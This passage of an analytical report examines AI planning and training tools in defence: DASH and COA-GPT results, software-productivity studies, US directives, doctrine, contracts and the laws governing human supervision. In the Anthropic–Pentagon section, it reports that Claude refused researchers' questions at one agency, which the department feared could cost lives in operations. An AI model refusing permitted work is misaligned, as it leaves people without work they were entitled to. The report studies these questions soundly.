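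If the crew wants the best plan and not just a workable one, the software would save only two minutes. Checking all ten of its plans would take 20 minutes, compared with 22 to write and check three by hand. The wider choice may still be worth having.

### What the 97 per cent in DASH 3 measured

DASH 3, in September 2025, compared software with people on problems that included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software generated courses of action in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. Of the best tool's plans, 97 per cent were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the people's. The organisers monitored the output for invented facts and saw none.

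The Air Force evaluated the plans, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Neither account gives the evaluators' criteria or indicates whether they knew which plans came from software. These omissions matter because whether a plan is "viable" is partly a matter of opinion, and the Air Force was also sponsoring the tools.

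Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, gave Breaking Defense several other reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, set a one-hour limit and put them under stress. Most of the participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved other domains. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and weapons data they normally work with.

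People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The people, unlike the software, forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written material into a form its program could use. The reported time of "under one minute" probably doesn't include that preparation. In a real crisis, someone would have to repeat it whenever intelligence arrived in a new format.

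The comparison also favours the software because the 97 per cent is the result for the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent is for people in general. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew, but the Air Force has not published scores for the other tools. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was sceptical at first but came to like the software, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. That description makes the output sound less finished than the 97 per cent figure does.

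Chance is a smaller concern than whether the two groups had a comparable task. If the evaluators had judged 29 of 30 machine plans and 12 of 25 human plans viable (counts invented to match the published percentages), the 95 per cent confidence intervals would run from about 83 to nearly 100 per cent for the machine plans and from about 28 to 69 per cent for the human ones. These intervals don't overlap even with so few plans, but plans from the same crew or tool resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger.

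The simulation also could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. The bad plan Claude cited from DASH 2 had a weather error, and a test with little weather would probably catch fewer such errors.

DASH 3 is still useful evidence that well-prepared software can keep track of a lot of unfamiliar data better than people can when they have an hour to absorb it. Commanders may well want help in that situation. But the experiment does not show that software is twice as good as a staff doing work it knows, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If the steps took equal time and followed one after another, removing one would shorten the process by about 8 per cent.

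In another DASH experiment in July 2026, an integrated crew under a Space Force officer tested tools for recommending actions and generating plans. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes runs with and without the companies' software but gives no times or scores. The host unit's veterans wrote the scenarios, which probably made them realistic. Companies saw measurements from each run immediately, which helps them improve a product but also lets them tune it to the test.

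### COA-GPT, an earlier Army test

A 2024 test of COA-GPT, the US Army's experimental planning assistant, is more fully documented. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) used a modified version of the video game StarCraft II in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, received the mission, the terrain and the position of every unit. It produced plans in seconds, giving each friendly unit one order at the start. For each version of the assistant, the researchers generated five plans and simulated each plan ten times.

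One human expert played the same scenario 15 times. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 per cent below the expert on average, after a person had told it how to use its aircraft and where to send its other forces. Those hints were the same for every plan and included good tactical advice, so the score partly reflects human input.

The score was also a poor guide to what a commander would want. A force gained ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and each friendly unit that crossed a bridge, and lost ten for each friendly unit destroyed or retreating across one. Leaving bridges aside, a plan that destroyed ten enemy units and lost six would score 40 points, the same as a plan that destroyed six and lost two. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the expert and the other AI systems. Goecks and Waytowich plausibly suggest that this was because the expert could give new orders throughout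 the battle, while COA-GPT's units had to follow their first ones.

The expert played a battle while COA-GPT wrote a plan for one, so the study did not compare two ways of planning. Nobody timed a human staff writing a plan. The 50 simulations per version are also weaker evidence than the number suggests, because the game is mostly deterministic and nearly all the variation came from the five plans. Much newer models have since replaced GPT-4 Turbo, so the result is a poor estimate of what a planning assistant could do in 2026. The study is still a good example of why evaluators should report casualties separately from a total score.

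### Teammates and opponents in training

Training exercises need people to play the other pilots, controllers and enemies. In Australia, defence scientists, Macquarie University and the simulation company PLEXSYS have tried giving some of those parts to AI agents. The scientists watched experienced operators in simulated command posts, modelled the agents on high-performing teams and used language models so that the agents could talk naturally with trainees. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2026), participants in the trials could not reliably tell the agents from human role players.

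The department calls this a sign of the system's "fidelity and effectiveness". It is evidence of fidelity, at least in conversation, but the department has not reported a test of effectiveness, which would mean that trainees became better battle managers. A convincing role player may also be wrong for some lessons, because an instructor sometimes needs a pilot who mishears an instruction or reports late. Agents modelled on excellent teams may not do this unless told to.

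*Developing Responsive and Adaptive Artificial Agents for Team Training* (2019), a summary from Australia's defence research agency, DST, describes a project that aimed to build agents "capable of facilitating and enhancing the training of human teams". *Human-inspired strategies for controlling swarm systems* reports a related experiment in which novices did a herding task in virtual reality and performed about as well with an artificial agent as with a human expert. The result is encouraging, but a good partner can raise a team's score without teaching the novice anything. To measure learning, the researchers would have to test the novices again without the partner.

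Other studies found that artificial teammates changed how people worked together. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a research review, describes a simulated drone mission in which teams with one artificial member did as well as all-human novice teams but worse than teams that included an expert. The teams with an artificial member also volunteered less information, whereas good teams in this task tend to share what others need before being asked. *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* describes a similar reconnaissance task in which people working with an agent through text messages communicated more rigidly, and their teams did worse when something unexpected happened.

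Those agents were much less fluent than current language models, so current agents may not share the weakness. It is still worth testing whether trainees who spend months with an agent that always answers promptly and in the correct format pick up habits that fail with a human crew.

Some civilian evidence suggests that people can learn from such agents. *Using Cognitive Agents to Train Negotiation Skills* reports three experiments with an agent that plays a bargaining game. In the first, the agent used the same common strategies as people; in the second, its human partners found it believable; and in the third, people who practised with it got better at the game. The Australian trials have only reached the equivalent of the second experiment. The improvement in the third may not carry over to air battle management, which is a far more complicated skill than a bargaining game.

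AI opponents are at a similar stage. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (2025) presents simulated fighter pilots that learned by trial and error and that people can now fight in VR-Forces, a widely used military simulator. The system works, and the next step would be to test whether human pilots fly better after using it. A talk listed in ITEC's *Advancing air combat training, innovations in virtual simulation and red agent development* (2025) covered enemy agents that developers had tested against human-controlled aircraft. Such tests help developers improve the agent, but they do not show whether trainees learn to fight a real enemy or only to exploit patterns in one program's behaviour.

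Indian officers have made broader claims. The Indian Express quotes one saying that AI-driven simulations "add realism" and give commanders "decision superiority", but it reports no scores to compare exercises with and without AI.

### More practice or better practice

AI could improve training by reducing the number of staff each exercise needs, so that armed forces can run exercises more often, even if no single exercise gets better. Suppose an exercise needs five human role players, and agents can replace them all with one person supervising. The same five people could then support five exercises. Trainees would probably learn more over the year if they learned as much from each exercise as before, and they might still learn more if they learned half as much from each.

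None of the projects above has published its cost per exercise or how many additional exercises it made possible. The Australian work continues under a contract worth more than $3 million. If a human role player cost $100 an hour, a hypothetical rate, the agents would have to replace more than 30,000 hours of role play to recover that sum, excluding running costs. A large training system might do so over several years, but a small specialist course probably would not. The contract also pays for research, so recovering the full sum through role play alone is a demanding standard.

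Training analytics would help by showing instructors which skills to work on. The Indian Express reported that the Indian Army presented an AI-enabled learning management system for training at a summit in February 2026, but the report gives no results from the system. In the July 2026 DASH experiment, software assessed every run as it happened. This is technically close to training analytics, although its purpose was to evaluate the companies' tools rather than trainees.

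A useful test of training analytics would compare the later performance of two groups of trainees, one whose instructors see the software's analysis and one whose instructors don't. Showing that the software's marks agree with an instructor's is not enough. Simulators easily record how quickly a trainee answers and how many aircraft the trainee handles, but they are worse at recording whether the trainee had a good reason to wait. An instructor who relied on the easily recorded measures could teach trainees to answer quickly but wrongly.

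### Activity and output in software development

Software companies keep detailed records of who changed what and when, so researchers can follow AI's effects from the first draft to the finished product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product.

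He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer began using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This removes fixed differences between people. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they used AI, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect. The same problem would affect any comparison between GenAI.mil's "power users" and everyone else.

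Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and rose further as they used it more. The company's pull requests per engineer roughly doubled, but only in the tenth month. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Because developers chose when and how much to use AI, He and colleagues are not confident about the exact size of the gain, but they are confident that AI raised output.

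With the extra changes, the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. Automated reviews came to cover more changes than human reviews did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did fixes after merging. This suggests that quality did not decline, although a lightly reviewed change may contain a fault that takes years to appear.

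Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched users of AI tools with similar developers in a sample of more than 100,000 people on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. The cumulative increase in commits, or saved changes, was 40 per cent with tools that complete a line of code, 140 per cent once developers also had interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents. MIT Sloan's account of the study gives smaller increases of 50 per cent for projects and 30 per cent for releases, while Quartz (2026) reports 741 per cent more lines of code and 20 per cent more releases. In both accounts, most of the extra activity did not result in extra products. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total use did not rise.

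Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula in economics shows how strong this effect can be. If *A* is the work AI does, *H* is human work and both have equal weight, output *Y* is

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. When *A* and *H* are both 1, *Y* is also 1. If AI's part rises by 180 per cent to 2.8 and human work stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited AI work would raise it to no more than 1.26. This example assumes equal weights, and output could rise further if people moved from writing code to testing and releasing it.

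Review is one possible bottleneck, and projects handle it differently. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of pull requests by agents in popular public projects, though people may have read some of them without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human colleagues formally reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such traces. The gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it. Reviewers also left fewer comments per line on every kind of change, including those without AI, possibly because they had more to read and gave less attention to all of it.

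### What carries over to defence work

The bottleneck is probably the finding that carries over best from software development to military work. A planning staff that can generate 300 options still has only one commander to choose among them, and an office that drafts reports faster still needs someone with the authority and knowledge to approve them. Counting drafts, plans or agent sessions measures activity, as counting commits does in software. The equivalent of a software release is a report that readers accept without correction, or a plan that units can execute.

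Productivity gains should be slow to appear in military use too. He and colleagues found that the gains came with months of use, which is a reason not to dismiss GenAI.mil for its low early session counts. But they studied a company with enthusiastic managers and no limits on AI use, and they regard its results as closer to an upper bound than an average. The Pentagon, by contrast, has less computing capacity than it wants. The company's gains were also mostly in newer code, with little improvement in old code, which suggests smaller gains for armed forces that maintain programs for decades.

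In the earlier studies that He and colleagues review, programmers using AI were 21 to 56 per cent faster in controlled experiments, but experienced open-source developers were 19 per cent slower. A public-sector study found no significant change. Because the results vary so widely, it would be unwise to apply any one figure to a defence office.

The flat rate of reversals is the finding least applicable to defence. A company that sells software online can withdraw a bad change within minutes, after annoying some customers. A fault in a logistics system may leave a unit without spare parts, and a fault in a weapon may go unnoticed until someone fires it. Defence programs therefore go through more testing and security approval. Those stages could catch more of AI's mistakes, but they are also the slow human steps that limit gains in finished output.

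### A trial that would settle a claim

The DASH 3 planning claim would be good to test properly, because the Air Force already has the site, scenarios and software. Each study so far lacks something such a test would need.

| Study | Who used the AI | What judged quality | How it treated checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Every crew, after a run without it | Air Force assessment of valid solutions and errors | No separate time published |
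| DASH 3 | Operators working with seven development teams | Air Force evaluation of viability | No separate time published |
| COA-GPT | No human planning group for comparison | Points in a game | Few minutes in all, including the commander's input |
| He and colleagues | Developers who chose to | Later reversals and fixes | Number of reviews per reviewer |

The trial should assign planning teams at random to work with or without the software. Large organisations can do this during normal business. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company that gave a random subset of developers an AI coding assistant. Those developers completed 26 per cent more tasks, with a standard error of about ten percentage points. Even with 4,867 people in the sample, the true effect could plausibly lie between 6 and 46 per cent. When the Pentagon has too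 few licences or training places for everyone, it could draw lots to decide who gets them first.

People outside the programme should write the scenarios, including some familiar to the teams and some unfamiliar. The companies should submit their final software before seeing any of the scenarios. Both groups need the same briefing and time limit, and the group with the software needs enough practice to use it competently. The trial should also collect some plans produced by the software alone, to show whether people improve them.

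A clerk would then put every plan into the same format and remove anything that identifies its source. Two experienced officers with no stake in the software would grade each plan separately, using criteria agreed in advance. They should also keep a count of serious errors, because a high average grade could hide a plan that would get a crew killed. Finally, the graders should guess which plans came from software. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed and the grades are less reliable.

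Timing should start when the briefing arrives and stop when a named officer is willing to sign the plan. The measured time then includes the checking and rework in the net-saving formula, as well as the time spent converting data for the software. The officer should sign only after making the checks they would make in a real operation. Otherwise the group with the software could finish sooner by not reading its output.

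How many plans the trial needs depends on the size of the effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

plans, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of viable plans in the two groups. If the software raises viability from 48 to 70 per cent, *n* is about 75. Plans from one team resemble each other, so with five plans per team and a modest correlation of 0.2 between them, the number rises by a factor of 1.8 to 135 plans, or 27 teams in each group. If the software really raises viability from 48 to 97 per cent, a handful of teams per group would be enough. The more impressive the claim, the cheaper it is to confirm.

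The same approach works for training, with a third group added. Two groups would practise for equal hours, one with agents and the other with human role players. The third would practise with agents for as many hours as the cost of the human role players would buy. All trainees would then take a test with an unfamiliar human crew, immediately after practice and again a few months later. Instructors who don't know how each trainee practised would grade it. Comparing the first two groups would show whether an hour with agents teaches as much as an hour with human role players. The third group's results would show whether the extra practice bought with the same money makes up for any difference.

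The trial should be easy to repeat because the software may change before the results are ready, especially since the department wants new models in use within 30 days of release. If the Air Force kept a stock of unused scenarios and a standing panel of graders, it could test each new version in a few days and publish the scores without revealing the scenarios.

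## What directives, doctrine, contracts and laws require of human supervisors

Checking each line of a weekly report is largely an officer's choice, but other checks are compulsory, so the rules partly determine how much time an agent can save. The most detailed American rules apply to weapons and software. Broader duties cover agents that only advise. These duties make a person responsible for the result but rarely specify what that person has to check. The law of armed conflict goes further when the advice concerns an attack, requiring the people planning the attack to verify the target, whatever software they use.

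### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds every part of the department and covers a weapon's design, purchase, testing and use. Developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

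That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It does not require a human in the loop. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the directive's 2012 edition defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human input. The directive sets conditions for such weapons but does not ban any, as Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time (Breaking Defense, 2023).

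For example, a ship's captain might switch on a defensive gun for two hours and restrict it to incoming missiles in one sector, without approving any individual shot. The captain exercises judgement by choosing the time, place and type of target. Whether that level of judgement is appropriate depends partly on how likely a civilian aircraft is to enter the sector.

Some of the directive's other requirements are easier to check. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, stop or ask the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to see which actions are theirs and which are the system's, and how to switch functions on and off. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and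 the rules of engagement.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected, are exempt. Supervised systems are also exempt if they defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks by engaging objects such as missiles. This exemption probably covers the captain's gun.

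A modified weapon needs new approval if changes to its algorithms or mission take it outside what the officials approved. If developers build weapons around commercial language models, a full senior review would be hard to complete in time, since Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of release. Programme offices would therefore have a motive to call a new model a minor change.

### The boundary between weapons and decision support

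The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. An agent that plans patrols or ranks intelligence reports normally falls in the last group. The agents the Army wants for attacking enemy networks with "minimal human oversight" would probably be exempt as cyber capabilities, although they would do far more than advise.

Suppose an agent ranks ten boats by how threatening they look, an officer picks the top one, and a missile hits it. Because the officer selected the target, the missile counts as a semi-autonomous weapon and needs no senior review. The directive sets no minimum time for the officer's choice. Its testing rules apply to the missile but arguably not to the ranking agent if that is a separate program, even though the ranking largely determined which boat the missile hit. If the department removed the officer and connected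 the agent directly to the launcher, the combination would be an autonomous weapon and would normally need approval.

Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A narrower remedy would be to keep the definition and extend the testing rules to any software that recommends targets. That would close much of the gap, but it could also bring ordinary maps and databases under weapons rules, since targeting staff rely on those too.

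The department's AI Ethical Principles, adopted in February 2020, apply to its AI capabilities in general and cover some of what the directive leaves out. Personnel must "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. The department must also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A 2021 memorandum added tenets of "responsible AI", but it is "not a department instruction", as Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, says in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

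Hegseth's direction to GenAI.mil users to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use" imposes the broadest checking duty. Read literally, it would require the officer with the weekly report to check all fifteen lines. It does not define verifying, so either a quick read-through or an hour spent checking the original records could satisfy it.

### Targeting doctrine and the Pentagon's reply

Joint targeting doctrine covers how American forces decide what to strike, so it applies to agents that advise on targets. Joint doctrine is authoritative, and commanders follow it unless exceptional circumstances justify departing from it. The Pentagon revised the targeting volume in April 2026 without announcing it. The text is unclassified but not public, and the available quotations come from a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried.

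A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions". It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". These forecasts don't authorise anyone to field such a system, and an autonomous weapon would still have to meet the conditions in Directive 3000.09.

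For now, the doctrine directs the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". Commanders are responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area and for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. The doctrine also states a need for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for decisions made with AI but, according to Bloomberg, does not supply them. Targeting officers therefore know not to rely too much on an agent, but they do not know how much checking is enough.

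When Bloomberg asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official also repeated the department's assurance that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

The reply does not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future. The official did not define "critical", so it is hard to tell how reassuring the reply is. Choosing a target is surely critical, but filtering the reports used to make that choice may not be. The assurance would be easier to check if the department listed the decisions it covers.

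### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), binds the heads of the defence department, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It covers every kind of AI, including agents that only advise. Its main purpose is to speed up adoption, and it attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations.

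Agencies must ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. A human on the loop would satisfy this definition, because it doesn't require a person to approve an action beforehand.

The memorandum also keeps commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for preventing unlawful surveillance, censorship and ideological bias, and for protecting privacy and civil liberties. Other rules would have to establish a commander's accountability for an agent's other errors, such as misreading a ship's track.

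The memorandum left most of the detail on supervision to later policies with short deadlines. Gallego (2026), a letter to Hegseth from Senator Ruben Gallego, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the 90-day deadlines fell on 3 September 2026. By then Hegseth had to update Directive 3000.09, which he must also review every year. The White House budget office and the committee responsible for national security systems had to issue a policy on governing AI in those systems by the same date. A classified annex was also due, and the public would not be able to see any supervision rules in it. By the 120-day deadline of 3 October, officials had to develop a training curriculum and submit standard methods for testing AI. The department does not appear to have published a new version of the weapons directive, so the January 2023 version appears to still apply.

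Gallego fears that a hurried update could weaken testing and commanders' ability to exercise judgement. In the excerpt of his letter quoted by DefenseScoop (2026), he credits the current directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area and can be stopped. He warns that cutting those safeguards risks friendly fire and harm to civilians. A yearly review could also tighten the rules, for instance by extending them to agents that recommend targets, but the memorandum's emphasis on removing barriers makes that less likely.

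### AI-generated software

The clearest requirement for human approval is in "Accelerated Mission Software", an instruction that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed on 31 August 2026. It took effect on 8 September. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the instruction classes AI-generated code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to security or safety. Developers and their teams "remain fully accountable" for the security, functionality and integrity of code they generate or modify with AI.

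The instruction also requires reviewers to check all AI-generated code for security vulnerabilities, effects on safety, logical errors, subtle bugs and possible breaches of copyright or licences before adding it to a program. The code then goes through the same kinds of security tests as human-written code. Teams must keep a record of the models, versions and important data sets they used, which would help an investigator find other code from a faulty model.

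Other provisions limit an agent's authorised scope. According to MeriTalk, developers may not enter non-public code or documents into a generative AI service unless the service is approved and runs on the department's own systems. Suppliers of approved services must let officials audit their use and must guarantee that they won't train outside models on government data.

Press accounts mention human approval only for critical functions, so automated review may be enough for other changes if the department would accept it for code written by people. The amount of human review required then depends largely on who decides which functions are critical. A program that formats maintenance records, for example, could be classed as non-critical even though a mechanic relies on it to decide whether an aircraft can fly.

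The instruction covers agents when they produce code, scripts or automated tests, but not when they write a memo to a commander. It is less clear whether it covers an agent that an office worker builds in GenAI.mil by describing a task in ordinary language, because the worker may never see any code. If the department treats that description as text rather than code, a faulty agent could spread through many offices without the review that a ten-line script would need.

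Checks can be shallow even under a specific rule if the number of changes grows faster than the number of reviewers, as it did at the software company He and colleagues studied.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and use limits in contracts

Suppliers can also require human control through limits in their contracts. The Pentagon began using Claude AI models, made by the American company Anthropic, in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The department later sought to use Claude for "all lawful uses". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that Anthropic objected to two of these uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

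Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the technology is not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Anthropic's terms would therefore have required a human in the loop in cases where Directive 3000.09 does not.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, describes the limits more broadly. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint on CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. He argues that a company that forbids such work is a risk to the department's supply chain because its suppliers include weapons developers. The broader description matters for decision support because a ban on battle management could cover an agent that only drafts options for a commander, while a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not.

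After the talks failed, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on 27 February 2026, and gave the defence department and others six months to phase it out. WFMD reports that Hegseth announced the same day that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk. He made the formal determination on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

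On 27 August, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". She found that the designation under one law was invalid and violated the company's right to free speech, and she permanently barred the government from enforcing it.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerned risks from an "adversary", while the law in this case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The majority held that the government did not have to show hostile intent. It also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of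 its public statements.

The department's strongest argument was that a model might be unreliable in combat. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court found that concern reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malicious intent.

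On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motive. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that companies will avoid building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Unless the full court takes the case and rules differently,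 the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts.

The dispute involves both contract clauses and refusals trained into the model. A clause forbidding a use does not stop the software during a battle, because the Pentagon could break the clause and face a lawsuit afterwards. A model trained to refuse certain requests might stop, and an operator may not know in advance which requests it will refuse. Fear of deaths in combat is a good argument against unpredictable refusals but a weaker one against a clause that both sides can read before signing. The Pentagon could reply that even a clause lets a company overrule elected officials on lawful military operations.

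Trump's June memorandum applies the Pentagon's position on this to all suppliers. Agencies must use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can block or disable AI that American forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. For now, the department's rules and the law determine when a person has to decide, and suppliers have little power to demand more human oversight.

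### Bills in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation bill for the 2027 fiscal year on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would write into law the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing senior review, so that a defence secretary could no longer remove them by revising a directive.

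The draft also partly defines the phrase. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The department would have to keep records of the data and logic used to select each target, and a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft forbids using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid AI in nuclear targeting, which the draft doesn't forbid.

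The record-keeping duty could matter most for agents that advise. If an officer chose a target because of an agent's ranking, a complete record of the selection should include that ranking. The duty would apply to a separate decision-support program only if the final law's definition of covered systems included it. Enforcement is also weak, because the draft gives the Pentagon's operational testing office more work while the department has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

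A committee's draft has no legal force. The House and Senate must still agree on one text, which may drop or weaken these sections, and then send it to the president. The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act and S. 5601 also create no duties for supervisors unless Congress enacts them.

### British and NATO rules

British policy separates weapons from other AI less sharply than American policy does. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American wording, this allows the amount of control to vary with the situation and does not require a person to approve every shot.

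The ministry's directive on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, dates from November 2024 and applies to AI across British defence, including systems that only advise. Defence organisations have to appoint senior officers responsible for their use of AI, and teams have to assess ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life. The publication covers a British planning agent more clearly than Directive 3000.09 covers an American one, but it leaves the team to decide how much of the agent's output an officer should check.

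In 2021, NATO members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI. They include clear human responsibility, appropriate interaction between people and machines, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles cover AI in general, so they apply to NATO's command software as well as to weapons. They are a political commitment, and each member decides how to put them into its own rules. Two allied officers in the same headquarters could therefore use the same agent under different national requirements.

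### The law of armed conflict and UN talks

The law of armed conflict imposes duties on states and the people who fight for them, and software cannot take over those duties. The fullest statement of these duties is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Britain and Australia are parties to it, and the United States, which is not, accepts the core duties as customary law.

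Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if they learn it would be unlawful.

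The duty to take precautions applies most directly to decision support because it covers planners as well as the person who fires. Suppose the agent advising on the strait labels two boats as military because they left a naval port. If fishing boats also use that port and an analyst could easily find this out, the analyst should do so before recommending a strike. The agent's confidence in its label would not excuse the analyst from checking.

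How much verification is feasible depends on the circumstances. A crew facing an incoming missile can verify much less than a staff with a day to plan. An agent that drafts options in seconds gives the staff more time for verification, but a commander may prefer to attack sooner. A commander who had a day and spent ten minutes on verification would find it harder to argue that no more was feasible.

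Proportionality is harder to delegate. An agent might estimate that an attack would kill four civilians, and analysts could test that estimate against past strikes, but the commander must judge whether four deaths are excessive compared with the value of destroying a radar. To make that judgement, the commander needs to know how uncertain the estimate is, since "four" could mean between three and five or between none and forty.

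Parties to the protocol must also review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method, so, as with the American directive, it is unclear whether this duty covers such software.

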